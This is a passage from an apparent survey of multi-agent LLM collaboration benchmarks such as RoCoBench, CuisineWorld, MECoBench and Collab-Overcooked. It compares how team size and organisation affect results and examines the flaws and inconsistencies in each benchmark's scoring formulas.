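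Even two similar kitchens are hard to rank by difficulty. In the Forced Coordination layout of Overcooked-AI, one player has to pass three onions and a dish across the counter to make a soup, which is as many items as on level 6 of Collab-Overcooked. But passing them takes only eight actions, not counting walking, which would put the soup between levels 3 and 4. Onion soup is therefore among the hardest tasks if ranked by handovers, but near the middle if ranked by actions. Difficulty can also vary within the same layout. Zhang and colleagues reduced the recipe to two ingredients and the cooking time from 20 timesteps to 2, and asked for a single soup within 25 steps.

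Comparisons within a benchmark are safer when only one thing changes. The first three sandwich recipes in DV-RoCoBench use the same food and layout and differ only in length, and stages 1 and 2 of BattleAgentBench differ only in the randomly moving tanks. Comparing tasks from different benchmarks would require common measures, such as the minimum numbers of handovers and of actions per agent, and a time limit proportional to the length of the shortest solution. Sun and colleagues' reference action sequences contain most of this information for their 30 dishes. For tasks without such a sequence, someone would first have to find a shortest solution.

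## What changes with the size and organisation of the team?

Difficulty levels change the task but mostly keep the team the same. Researchers can also keep the task fixed and use a larger team, or one with a different way of assigning work. The entries in the comparison table's "Scalability" column make more sense as judgements of extensibility than of team size.

### The scalability column

Sun and colleagues don't define scalability, but in their appendix they use the word for the kitchen's editable layout file, which also sets what each utensil produces and how often random orders appear. The scalability column can hardly refer to team size, because Collab-Overcooked gets a tick there even though all its tasks have exactly two cooks.

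| Benchmark | Entry | Team size | Set of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCoBench | No | 2 or 3, fixed for each task | New tasks need hand-written code |
| VillagerBench | No | 1 to 8 in tests | A program generates escape rooms |
| LLMArena | No | 2, or 5 in Undercover | Open to any game with the standard interface |
| CivRealm | Yes | Varies during the game | Full game and short scenarios |
| BattleAgentBench | No | 1 to 8, fixed for each stage | Seven stages |
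| TDW-MAT | No | 2 | Two versions |
| CuisineWorld | Yes | 2 to 4 in tests | Users can add dishes and levels |
| Collab-Overcooked | Yes | 2 | Users can edit the layout file |

If the column refers to extensibility, the cross for LLMArena is a mistake. Chen and colleagues chose the PettingZoo library so that other researchers could add games that follow its interface, and describe the result as "robust scalability". If the column refers to team size, the cross is right, but Collab-Overcooked should have one too. VillagerBench should have a tick under either meaning. The cross for RoCoBench is fair, since anyone who adds a task has to write the code that describes the scene to the agents and interprets their commands.

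Some newer work avoids the ambiguity. *CoLLAB* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein) scales the number of agents separately from the complexity of the decisions and the form in which agents receive the problem. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives team size its own column in a table of related benchmarks. That table also contains a slip, since it lists teams of two or three for VillagerBench and omits the tests with one, four and eight agents.

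### More builders and more cooks

Dong and colleagues tested teams of different sizes on two of VillagerBench's construction tasks, the simplest building and a complex one. They ran each combination of task and team size six times with GPT-4. Completion is the share of the blueprint's blocks that the team placed correctly, and speed is the percentage completed per minute.

| Agents | Simplest building: completion | Speed | Complex building: completion | Speed |
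|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 13.0 | 35% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 100% | 17.8 | 42% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 100% | 17.4 | 47% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 67% | 12.5 | 30% | 2.3 |

A second agent made work on the simplest building about 37% faster, and two more gave no further speedup. On the complex building, four agents were 1.7 times as fast as one. Teams of eight completed less of either building than a single agent did.

Dong and colleagues blame competition for resources and the growing burden on the LLM that plans for the team. A larger team gives this model a longer prompt and a more complicated plan to make. Lower blocks must also be placed first, which limits how many agents can work at once. On the simplest building, the score for how evenly the agents shared the working time fell from 93 with two agents to 56 with eight, which suggests that some of the eight had little to do.

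These tests don't establish the best team size, since they cover only two buildings and no team of five, six or seven. Dong and colleagues write that performance drops beyond eight agents, but in their results the drop comes somewhere between four and eight. The evidence for adding a third agent is broader. Over 100 construction tasks, three agents completed an average of 52% and two agents 36%. Over 100 cooking tasks, the figures were 85% and 74%. In the escape rooms, three agents did slightly worse than two (70% against 73%), but the puzzles change with the number of agents, so the two teams did not face the same rooms.

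*MindAgent* tested CuisineWorld with a dispatcher directing two, three or four cooks. The table gives GPT-4's average share of completed orders at each of the five intervals between orders. The benchmark's collaboration score is the average of these five shares.

| Pace of orders | 2 cooks | 3 cooks | 4 cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 32% | 37% | 35% |
| Fast | 49% | 55% | 59% |
| Medium | 71% | 79% | 79% |
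| Slow | 91% | 85% | 88% |
| Slowest | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| Collaboration score | 0.673 | 0.694 | 0.692 |

The researchers conclude that more agents generally work more efficiently together. This holds for adding a third cook to a team of two, which raised the score on nine of the 12 levels, but a fourth cook raised it further on only three levels.

Extra cooks helped when orders came quickly and hurt when they came slowly. The researchers suggest that the dispatcher struggles when there is too little work. Two cooks already complete nearly everything at the slowest pace, so a third or fourth can add little and may take a tool that another cook needs. But these averages are based on few orders. On one advanced level at the slowest pace, the team of four completed three of five orders, and the two it missed account for more than half of the gap between the averages for three and four cooks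 at that pace.

The effect of team size also depends on the model. On an intermediate level, Claude 2's collaboration score rose from 0.31 with two cooks to 0.47 with four. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 completed no orders on that level with any number of cooks.

In the games with human players, twelve people cooked alone or with up to three robots. They completed a larger share of orders with robots than alone. A second or third robot brought no statistically significant improvement over the first, and some players said they felt sidelined when there were more robots.

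### Dialogue or a central planner

Those two experiments added agents under one planner. Mandi and colleagues kept the number of robots in each RoCoBench task fixed and changed who made the plan, comparing the dialogue method with the fully informed central planner described earlier. Both methods used GPT-4 and received the same error messages when a plan failed. The table shows success rates over 20 runs per task.

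| Task | What the robots see | Dialogue | Central planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Floor | Different things | 95% | 100% |
| Arrange Cabinet | Different things | 75% | 90% |
| Make Sandwich | Different things | 80% | 96% |
| Pack Grocery | The same | 44% | 82% |
| Move Rope | The same | 65% | 50% |
| Sort Cubes | The same | 93% | 70% |

The planner averaged 81% and the dialogue 75%. The planner was always ahead when the robots saw different things, as expected, since it had complete information. But the largest gaps were in Pack Grocery and Sort Cubes, where every robot already sees where all the objects are, so missing information about the scene can't explain those gaps.

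Mandi and colleagues attribute the planner's failures in Sort Cubes to the difficulty of satisfying every robot's limits at once. In the dialogue, each agent mainly has to track the three panels it can reach. When they succeeded, the agents also needed fewer steps than the planner, 4.9 on average compared with 8.6. In Pack Grocery, the planner was better at using the error messages to correct individual points on the arms' paths. The difference in Move Rope is small enough to be due to chance, given 20 runs.

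How well the dialogue works also depends on what the agents can remember. When Mandi and colleagues removed the record of earlier rounds, success fell from 95% to zero in Sweep Floor and from 80% to 33% in Make Sandwich, but rose from 75% to 100% in Arrange Cabinet.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a central agent that received a perfect combination of all the observations usually earned more than agents that had to talk. GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini were exceptions on task-allocation problems. The paper attributes these exceptions to the central agent's lack of the deliberation that helps a group reach a good decision.

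*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the trade-off in terms from distributed computing, the study of many computers working on one job. It predicts that a team with a central coordinator will need fewer messages but that one slow member can hold up everybody. A team without a coordinator can reassign work during the task, but it sends more messages and has more conflicts. The paper's tests use programming tasks, where a conflict might be two agents changing the same file.

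Organisation also covers what each member can do. In the rabbit stew test described earlier, teams with divided abilities completed less of the task than teams of identical agents and worked more slowly, at 2.9% of the task per minute against 3.9%. The specialists had fewer skills than the identical agents and none that those agents lacked, so this result doesn't refute the usual argument for specialised roles.

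### MECoBench: open houses and separate zones

Liu and colleagues' *MECoBench* is the most systematic of these studies because it varies team size, organisation and communication in one environment. Its 96 household tasks run in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments. They follow eight templates, such as setting a dinner table or putting food in the fridge, and each task has two to seven subgoals. The agents run on models that read images as well as text. At every step, an agent receives four pictures of its surroundings and chooses an action such as walking, grabbing an object or opening a cabinet. By default, it also has a list of possible locations for each object.

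Each task comes in two versions with the same goals and furniture, which makes 192 test cases. In the parallel version, every agent can enter every room, so collaboration is optional. In the sequential version, the program divides the apartment into zones and confines each agent to its own, which forces the agents to collaborate by passing objects to each other at close range.

The table shows success rates for one agent and for pairs that exchanged messages.

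| Model | One agent, parallel | Two agents, parallel | Two agents, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 77% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85% | 94% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58% | 80% | 36% |
| GLM-4.6V | 59% | 72% | 1% |
| InternVL 3.5 241B | 83% | 72% | 3% |

Most models gained from a partner in the parallel version, and weaker models often gained most because they had more room to improve. In the sequential version, models that performed equally well alone could perform very differently in pairs. Gemma 4 31B and InternVL 3.5 241B each completed 83% of the tasks alone, but when the agents worked in separate zones, pairs of Gemma agents completed 82% and pairs of InternVL agents only 3%.

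To study larger teams, Liu and colleagues used the parallel version and two Qwen3-VL models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They fixed the team's total steps at 60.

| Agents | Steps each | 8B, with messages | 8B, without | 32B, with messages | 32B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35% | 35% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 30 | 46% | 27% | 80% | 58% |
| 3 | 20 | 52% | 40% | 83% | 50% |
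| 4 | 15 | 47% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| 5 | 12 | 46% | Not tested | 74% | Not tested |

This test is stricter than those in VillagerBench and CuisineWorld, where each additional agent adds labor. Here the total number of steps is fixed, so the advantage of two agents over one must come from something else, such as starting in different rooms or correcting each other's mistakes.

Success peaked at three agents for the smaller model and four for the larger, though the larger model completed only one more task out of 96 with four agents than with three. On a measure of how early teams completed their subgoals, the larger model did best with two agents.

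Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicts between agents. With five agents on the larger model, the rate of duplicate grabs, in which several agents reach for the same object, rose to 57%. In one example, two agents announce that they will fetch the wine from the coffee table and then both try to pick it up. The simulator chooses one at random and the other loses its turn. The fixed total of steps may also contribute, since 12 steps leave an agent little time to find an object, carry it to another room and put it down.

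Larger teams did better on longer tasks. On tasks with seven objects, the larger model's success rate rose from 39% with one agent to 75% with four. Liu and colleagues report that the smaller model's rate doubled, from 8% to 15%, but there were about 13 such tasks, so this is a rise from one success to two.

### Messages, leaders and shared notes

In the basic setting of *MECoBench*, each agent can send one message to all the others before the team acts. Removing these messages hurt most where the agents depended on each other. In the sequential version, success fell from 82% to 18% for pairs of Gemma 4 31B and from 61% to 6% for pairs of Qwen3.5 9B. In the parallel version, the same pairs lost 11 and 7 points. The table above shows that adding agents without messages made the larger Qwen3-VL model perform worse.

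The content of the messages matters as well. Liu and colleagues used keywords to sort messages into types and compared runs with and without each type. Runs in which an agent asked another for a specific action, such as grabbing an apple, had a success rate about 12 points higher in the parallel version and 13 points higher in the sequential one. Runs in which agents divided up rooms or whole subtasks had a success rate 2 points higher in the parallel version but 11.5 points lower in the sequential one.

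These are correlations and can be misleading. For example, runs in which agents asked where a teammate was or what it was carrying succeeded less often, by 10 and 15.5 points. But those runs also had more objects to move and more agents that reported being stuck, so the questions were probably a sign of trouble rather than its cause.

Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways of organising the conversation. In a discussion, the agents speak in turn and can continue for another round if they disagree. Under a leader, the other agents report to one agent, which then gives each its next step. In teams of two, most models did best with a leader, but only by a small margin. Pairs of Gemma 4 31B completed 85% of the sequential tasks with a leader, 82% with single messages and 81% with discussion, while GPT-5.4 did equally well with all three. The leader's advantage faded as teams grew, because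 it had to read every report and assign every action. Dong and colleagues suspected the same bottleneck in their planner.

A stronger leader doesn't fully make up for weak workers. In a mixed team led by the stronger model, the success rate was only slightly above the midpoint between the rates of an all-weak and an all-strong team.

In one variant, instead of sending messages, the agents all wrote their plans, locations and claimed objects into a shared record. This used far less text than messages and raised success in the parallel version, but lowered it in the sequential version, where two agents have to meet at the right moment. Giving the leader the other agents' camera images as well as their reports helped Gemma 4 31B but lowered the success of Qwen3-VL 32B.

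A team can spread errors as well as information. In 1% to 1.5% of runs, an agent wrongly announced that the task was complete, and none of those runs succeeded. In another case, an agent mistook a bowl for a wineglass and picked it up, and the others stopped looking for the glass.

Liu and colleagues argue that partners protect a team against bad information from outside. When they added 30% false locations to the list of places to look, two agents completed more tasks than one, 82% against 76% for GPT-5-mini and 70% against 54% for Qwen3-VL 32B. They conclude that the relative benefit of a partner is greatest when the list contains errors, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5-mini completed 91% of tasks alone with a correct list, which left little room for a partner to improve the result. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the paper gives two different success rates for a pair with a correct list, 75%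 and 80%. If 75% is right, the benefit of a partner is practically the same with and without errors. If 80% is right, the benefit is larger without errors.

Liu and colleagues tested teams of at most five agents because the apartments are small and the tasks complex. *DecArena* (2026) tests large teams with no central coordinator, in which each agent has only local information and must find out which agent holds the resources it needs. Even strong models had trouble locating resources that were far away. In one experiment, each agent had two local sources of directions. Teams succeeded in 54% of cases when the sources agreed and in 27% when one pointed the wrong way.

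## What do the outcome scores measure?

All the comparisons of team sizes and planners depend on outcome scores, which each benchmark calculates in its own way. Some give credit only for a finished task, others give credit for each part of it, and LLMArena expresses every result as a share of GPT-4's. None of the formulas has a term for what the agents did for each other, apart from a VillagerBench measure of how evenly they divide their working time.

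### RoCoBench: success, steps and replanning

Mandi and colleagues report three figures for each method and task:

- The success rate is the share of runs in which the robots finish before the rounds run out.
- The number of steps is the average length of the successful runs.
- The number of replanning attempts is how many plans the robots make per round, on average, before they can act.

The success rate gives no partial credit, so a run in which two of three cubes reach their panels counts the same as one in which nothing moves.

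The other two figures, average steps and planning attempts per round, can look good for a method that often fails. In one test, Mandi and colleagues withheld the reasons a plan had failed and doubled the episode length to compensate. The robots then succeeded in 53% of Sort Cubes runs instead of 93%, but the average number of steps was 4.9 in both versions because it leaves out failed runs. Without a record of earlier rounds, the robots never completed Sweep Floor, but they averaged 1.0 planning attempts per round, the same as the full method, because their plans passed every check for format, reach and collisions.

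Some of the success rates that Mandi and colleagues report don't fit the stated number of runs. With 20 runs per task, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but the paper lists 44%, 82%, 93% and 96%. They probably ran some tasks a different number of times. For example, 93% would fit 14 successes in 15 runs.

### CuisineWorld: the collaboration score

The collaboration score in *MindAgent* is the average share of orders completed at several order intervals:

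CoS = (1/M) × Σ [completed orders ÷ (completed orders + failed orders)]

M is the number of intervals, which is five in the tests. The table shows GPT-4's results on level 3 with two cooks.

| Pace of orders | Completed | Completed + failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 10 | 26 | 38% |
| Fast | 10 | 17 | 59% |
| Medium | 11 | 13 | 85% |
| Slow | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Slowest | 11 | 11 | 100% |
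| **Collaboration score** | | | **0.764** |

The cooks completed between 10 and 12 dishes at every order interval. The share of orders they completed rose from 38% to 100% almost entirely because fewer orders came in, so the score depends heavily on which intervals the researchers chose. It also gives each interval the same weight. In total, the cooks completed 54 of the 79 orders across the five intervals, or 68%.

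The formula has no term for collaboration, so a cook working alone would get a collaboration score too. The tests with human players used the "team collaboration success rate" to compare five conditions, including one in which the person had no teammates.

The score also depends heavily on things other than teamwork. Without the game's error messages, GPT-4's score on this level fell from 0.764 to 0.311, because the dispatcher kept repeating the same mistakes and got stuck. A dispatcher in charge of a single cook would need those messages too.

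Another table in the paper, which compares GPT-4 with other models, gives 0.686 for what seems to be the same setting. The average is correct for the numbers in that table, but two of them, 11 of 18 orders at the medium pace and 11 of 13 at the slow pace, differ from those in the other tables. This looks like a copying error, since the other tables give 11 of 13 as the medium result. Three cooks scored 0.822 on this level, so the third cook added either 0.058 or 0.136, depending on which average is right.

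### TDW-MAT: transport rate and efficiency improvement

The transport rate is the share of target objects that the agents deliver within 3,000 frames. Unlike RoCoBench's success rate, it gives partial credit, so a team that delivers nine of ten objects scores 90%, no matter which agents carried them.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate an efficiency improvement, which compares the team with a solo baseline:

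efficiency improvement = difference between the two results ÷ the larger of the two

The solo baseline delivered 43% of the objects and two GPT-4 agents delivered 71%, so the improvement is (71 − 43) ÷ 71, or 39%. The usual calculation divides by the solo result and would give 65%. Dividing by the larger number makes gains look smaller, so a team that doubles the solo result has an improvement of 50%. The same formula works for C-WAH, which measures the number of steps needed, so the solo figure is normally the larger one.

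The weak point is the baseline, which on TDW-MAT is a conventional rule-based planner working alone. The 39% improvement therefore combines the effect of adding a second agent with the effect of replacing the planner with GPT-4. Two rule-based planners delivered 61%, so a partner helped a great deal even without an LLM. Two agents running on the open model Llama 2 delivered 53%, which counts as a 10% improvement even though two planners did better.

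A later study, *CaPo* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), makes it possible to separate the two effects on C-WAH. Its agents agreed on a long-term plan before acting and revised it whenever one of them found an object or finished a subtask. The study also ran a single CaPo agent on the same tasks. The improvements in the table come from applying the formula to the study's average step counts.

| C-WAH version | Conventional planner alone | One CaPo agent | Two CaPo agents | Improvement over the planner | Improvement over one CaPo agent |
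|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic descriptions | 111 steps | 93 steps | 51 steps | 54% | 45% |
| Images | 141 steps | 106 steps | 83 steps | 41% | 22% |

When the agents received images, the better agent accounted for 35 of the 58 steps saved and its partner for the other 23. These averages cover only ten episodes, but they show how much the measured saving depends on the choice of baseline.

The published improvements also don't always match the formula. In the version of TDW-MAT with perfect object recognition, the solo planner delivered 49% of the non-food objects, two of Zhang and colleagues' CoELA agents delivered 83%, and two CaPo agents delivered 87%. The formula gives improvements of 41% for CoELA and 44% for CaPo, but Liu and colleagues report 41% and 38%, so the better team appears to have gained less. They may have calculated the improvement for each episode and then averaged,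 which can give a different result from comparing the averages. Zhang and colleagues' own table has similar discrepancies. For Llama 2 agents moving food, the solo and team rates of 52% and 60% should give 13%, but the table has 3%.

The time limit also affects the scores. With the older model GPT-3.5, CaPo agents had delivered 23% of the objects after 1,000 frames and CoELA agents 10%. At the full 3,000 frames, with perfect object recognition, the rates were 84% and 72%. The relative advantage of planning ahead is much larger if the run ends early.

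In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues published newer TDW-MAT results for LLawCo. LLawCo's agents analyze their failed episodes and derive about five general rules, such as keeping accurate track of where objects are. The method then trains their model on successful episodes that followed the rules. The table shows transport rates for LLawCo and two older methods. "RoCo" is an adaptation of Mandi and colleagues' dialogue method.

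| Model | RoCo | CoELA | LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 37% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 76% | 73% | 82% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 66% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 65% | 73% | 80% |

LLawCo beat both older methods with every model. But a conventional planner in the same table scored 75%, higher than LLawCo with two of the four models. The planner's figures are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 for two rule-based planners with perfect object recognition. Even if LLawCo's agents had perfect recognition too, their best result is below the 85% that two GPT-4 agents reached in 2023. All four models are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do. The table has no solo baseline, so it doesn't show how much any of these agents gained from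 having a partner.

### VillagerBench: completion, efficiency and balance

Dong and colleagues calculate completion by dividing the number of signs of progress that a program detects by the number expected. In building tasks, the signs are blocks in the right place and facing the right way. Extra blocks don't lower the completion score, but they do lower a separate score that compares the building's appearance from several viewpoints with the blueprint.

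In cooking tasks, the agents earn points for ingredients and for useful actions, so a team that collects everything for a rabbit stew but never crafts it still gets part of the score. The 57% average for three identical agents on this task is therefore not the share of stews they finished.

Efficiency, the percentage completed per minute, includes the time the model takes to answer. In the escape rooms, a pair of agents running on Gemini Pro completed less than a pair running on GPT-4 (69% against 73%) but had slightly higher efficiency (153 against 149). Dong and colleagues attribute the higher efficiency to Gemini Pro's faster replies, which depend partly on Google's servers.

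The paper gives the calculation of balance in two steps, where tᵢ is the working time of agent i and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread:

t′ᵢ = (tᵢ − shortest time) ÷ (longest time − shortest time)

balance = 1 − σ(t′)

This formula doesn't work for two agents. If Alice works for 10 minutes, the first step turns their times into 1 and 0 whether Bob works for 9 minutes or 1. The standard deviation of 1 and 0 is 0.5, so the balance is 50% in both cases. If their times are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

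Dong and colleagues report an average balance of 95% for pairs on the construction tasks. Even if equal times count as 100%, the two agents would have had to work for exactly the same time in about 90% of tasks to reach that average. Equal times can't explain the results for single buildings. Pairs built each one six times, so the highest possible averages are 100%, 91.7% and 83.3%, but the paper reports 93.1% and 90.8%. Three agents could score at most 59% unless all their times were equal, but the paper reports 90% for teams of three on the construction tasks.

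Dong and colleagues must therefore have calculated something other than the printed formula. In an appendix, they measure how evenly agents contribute items by rescaling the standard deviation between a minimum and a maximum, instead of rescaling each agent's value. They may have treated working time the same way, but this is a guess. If they did, and if the maximum means that one agent did all the work, times of 10 and 9 minutes would score 95%. Without the actual calculation, it is hard to interpret the fall in balance from 93% with two builders to 56% with eight.

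### LLMArena: ratings relative to GPT-4

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models and used different scores for different games. In TicTacToe, ConnectFour, Texas Hold'em and Bargain, they used TrueSkill, a system that rates players from the results of their games. Every model started with a rating of 25. Beating a strong opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a weak one. The score was the average reward in Bid and Hanabi, and the undercover player's win rate in Undercover.

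The table covering all seven games gives each score as a percentage of the highest score in that game. GPT-4 came first in every game, so it has 100 in all of them, even in Undercover, where it won only 27 of 100 matches. Larger models did better on average. Models with about 70 billion parameters averaged 83, those with about 30 billion averaged 81 and those with about 10 billion averaged 71.

The normalized scores are not on the same scale. A model that ended at its starting rating of 25 would score 86 in TicTacToe and 94 in Texas Hold'em. It would score 103 in Bargain, because GPT-4's rating in that game ended at 24.3. Ratings stay fairly close to 25, whereas an average reward can drop to zero.

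One of Chen and colleagues' main conclusions is that numerical reasoning, modeling an opponent and team collaboration are especially difficult for LLMs. The models averaged 61 in Bid and 68 in Hanabi, compared with 79 over all seven games. These skills may well be difficult, but Bid and Hanabi are the two games that use average rewards, so some of the gap comes from the choice of scale, which undermines the conclusion.

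Hanabi, the only game that tests work with a teammate, has the strangest results:

| Model | Average reward | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 100 |
| AgentLM-7B | 0.44 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.39 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.38 | 84 |
| AgentLM-13B | 0.10 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.00 | 0 |

"7B" and "13B" stand for billions of parameters. AgentLM-7B nearly matched GPT-4 and scored far higher than AgentLM-13B, although its overall average of 70 was among the lowest. DeepSeek-7B, also a 7B model, scored zero.

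A likely reason is that all the teams played badly. This version of Hanabi has two colors with cards numbered from 1 to 5, and a team's points for each color equal the highest card it has played, so a perfect game is worth 10 points. If the rewards in the table are in these points, GPT-4's teams averaged less than half a point, and the normalized score of 98 means only that AgentLM-7B did about as badly as GPT-4.

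Chen and colleagues found a cause in the models' moves. Most models often gave hints but seldom discarded cards to earn more, then played cards without knowing enough about them. The score alone would not show this, nor would it distinguish a team that played recklessly from one that never played a card.

Understanding the Bid results also requires looking at the moves. If both players are rational, each should bid half of its valuation. The models' median bids were on average 52% higher than that. DeepSeek-67B bid so much that it gained little from winning, and it scored 20 out of 100.

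The published figures also contain errors. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen-72B scored 26 points lower than the smaller Qwen-14B in Undercover, which they describe as an exception to the advantage of larger models. In their table of raw scores, however, both models won 17 games.

### BattleAgentBench: points for hits

In the two driving stages, Wang and colleagues score an agent by how much closer it is to the base at the end than at the start, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. An agent that drives away from the base gets a negative score. In the other five stages, the agents earn one point for every hit on a tank and five for every hit on a base. If the model under test controls two tanks, their points are added.

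In stage 3, a pair might score eight points by hitting the enemy base once and destroying three NPC tanks. The score would be the same whether one tank attacked while the other defended or one did everything while its partner stood still. The agents also have to protect their own base but earn no points for it, so the scoring favors two attackers over the sensible split of one attacker and one defender.

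### Why the scores can't be compared

Even when two benchmarks both report percentages, the same figure means different things:

| Score | What 75% means |
|---|---|
| RoCoBench success rate | The robots finished the whole task in three quarters of the runs |
| CuisineWorld collaboration score | The cooks completed three quarters of the orders, averaged over five paces |
| TDW-MAT transport rate | The agents delivered 7.5 of ten objects on average |
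| VillagerBench completion, for buildings | Three quarters of the blocks were right, whether or not any building was finished |
| LLMArena normalized score | The model got three quarters of GPT-4's score |

For BattleAgentBench's driving stages, Wang and colleagues also report the percentage of the distance to the base that the agent covered. The points in the other five stages are not percentages.

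The difference between full and partial credit can be large. Zhou and colleagues report both for the same runs of the PARTNR-Dialog household tasks. CoELA agents running on Gemma 3 met 68% of the requirements on average but completed only 42% of the tasks. RoCo agents running on the smaller Llama model met almost the same share of the requirements, 69%, but completed 52% of the tasks. The name of a score can also be misleading, since Zhou and colleagues call the TDW-MAT transport rate a "success rate".

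Even one method's scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, because researchers often adapt the method. In Mandi and colleagues' original version of RoCo, the robots talk before every action. In Zhou and colleagues' adaptation, the agents have three rounds of dialogue at the start of the episode and cannot communicate afterwards. Test conditions also affect the scores. In Liu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4, RoCo agents delivered 60% of the non-food objects when a vision model had to identify them and 82% when the simulator did.

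Each benchmark also has its own time limit. A team limited to 15 steps may fail a task it would have finished in 20, and there is no common rule for converting TDW-MAT's 3,000 frames into BattleAgentBench's 80 turns. Gains over a solo baseline would be easier to compare across benchmarks, because the team and the lone agent have the same limit. But this works only if the lone agent uses the same model and program as the team, as in the CaPo tests on C-WAH and Dong and colleagues' tests with one to eight builders.

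## How can the steps of collaboration be scored?

Researchers can score the steps of collaboration by comparing agents' actions with a reference sequence, as in Collab-Overcooked. They can also check the actions against the rules of the simulated world, trace a success back to the actions that led to it, or ask a language model to grade the team.

### Comparing a cook with a reference

Sun and colleagues wrote reference action sequences by hand for all 30 dishes, with a separate list for each cook. Some dishes have several references because, for example, Alice can prepare two ingredients in either order. The program then uses the reference that matches best. The Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES) measures how closely one cook's actions follow that cook's reference:

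TES = (1 + β²) × D ÷ (m + β² × n)

- m is the number of actions in the reference.
- n is the number of actions the cook has carried out.
- D is the number of reference actions the cook has completed in order, counting from the first.
- β is a weight, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.95.

D is the strictest part because it counts reference actions only if they appear in order in the cook's record, and it stops at the first one missing, even if the cook carried out all the later ones. Other actions in between don't end the count, but each of them increases n and so lowers the score. If β were 1, m and n would have equal weight. At 0.95, n has slightly less, which slightly reduces the penalty for surplus actions.

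Suppose Alice's reference has four actions: pick up a potato, put it on the chopping board, cut it and pick up the slices. β² is 0.9025, so the scores are as follows:

| What Alice has done | n | D | Calculation | TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first two actions | 2 | 2 | 3.805 ÷ 5.805 | 0.655 |
| The first two, then the correct third | 3 | 3 | 5.7075 ÷ 6.7075 | 0.851 |
| The first two, then a wrong action | 3 | 2 | 3.805 ÷ 6.7075 | 0.567 |
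| The first two, a wrong action, then the third and fourth | 5 | 4 | 7.61 ÷ 8.5125 | 0.894 |
| All four and nothing else | 4 | 4 | 7.61 ÷ 7.61 | 1.000 |

Sun and colleagues compare TES with ROUGE-L, a standard measure for comparing texts that is based on the longest series of items two lists share in the same order. In their example, Alice should chop some tofu, pick it up and put it on the counter. She chops the tofu but then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter instead. The command for using the counter doesn't name the object, so her last action matches the last action in the reference. ROUGE-L counts it and gives her 0.8. TES stops counting at the missing fourth action and gives her 0.6, which is fairer because Bob can't use the egg.

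### From actions to requests

The Incremental Trajectory Efficiency Score (ITES) is the change in TES when a cook's record gains one or more actions. In the potato example, the correct third action adds 0.195 and the wrong one subtracts 0.088. Sun and colleagues treat a positive change as progress. A change of zero or less means the new actions were wrong, redundant or too early.

They use the same calculation to judge requests. When Bob asks Alice for something, the program adds the requested actions to Alice's record, as if she had already carried them out, and recalculates her TES. If it rises, Bob's request counts as correct. To judge the response, the program does the same with the actions Alice generates in reply. The two results can differ, as in the earlier example where Alice added the chopping-board step that Bob had forgotten. The paper's headings for that example and the one with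 the misnamed dispenser contradict the explanations below them, but the explanations agree with the formula.

These calculations lead to three scores:

- **Initiating Capability (IC)** is the share of the required collaborations for which an agent made a correct request.
- **Responding Capability (RC)** is the share for which an agent gave a correct response.
- **Progress Completeness (PC)** is the average of the cooks' TES values at the end of the run.

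Progress Completeness gives credit for unfinished dishes. Suppose Alice does all seven of her actions for Baked Pumpkin Soup but uses two more to put an unwanted egg on the counter. Her TES is 0.881. Bob starts the oven but runs out of time after three of his nine actions, and his TES is 0.488. The pair's Progress Completeness is 0.684, although the success rate counts the run as a failure. A pair that delivers the soup can also score below 1 if either cook did something unnecessary.

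IC and RC use only the sign of the change in TES, so a partly wrong request can count as correct. In the potato example, suppose Alice has done the first two actions and Bob asks for the correct third action plus two useless ones. The request would count as correct because her TES would rise from 0.655 to 0.670. With three useless actions, her TES would fall to 0.606 and the request would count as wrong. The formula implies that a request always counts as correct if at least half of its actions continue the reference.

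The rule is most lenient at the start of a task, when TES is zero and one useful action is enough for a request to count as correct. Bob might ask Alice to pick up a pumpkin, cut it, pick up the slices and put them on the counter. If he forgot the chopping board, Alice couldn't follow his instructions exactly. But picking up the pumpkin is the correct first action, so her TES would rise from 0 to 0.179 and the request would count as correct. In the earlier example, Bob made the same mistake but asked only for the cutting, and his request counted as wrong.

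### When the reference leaves something out

The method depends on having a complete list of good solutions. Sun and colleagues think this is possible for their dishes because each recipe is a fixed sequence of steps. They give Baked Pumpkin Soup a single reference because they say there is only one way to complete it. However, Alice could also fetch the dish first, leave it on the counter, which holds three items, and then prepare the pumpkin. This would delay Bob slightly, but the pair should still finish within the time limit.

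Alice would then have carried out exactly the seven actions in her reference, in a different order. The count would start only when she picked up the pumpkin. It would stop at five because she never fetches a dish after that, so her TES would be 0.714. If Bob had asked for the dish first, his request would count as wrong, although it would have helped complete the order.

Most of the other benchmarks allow far more solutions. In TDW-MAT, one agent can deliver ten objects in more than 3.6 million orders, before counting the ways to share the work with a partner. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments benchmark designers could list only representative solutions, which would bias the scores. Agents that found an unlisted solution would look worse than they were.

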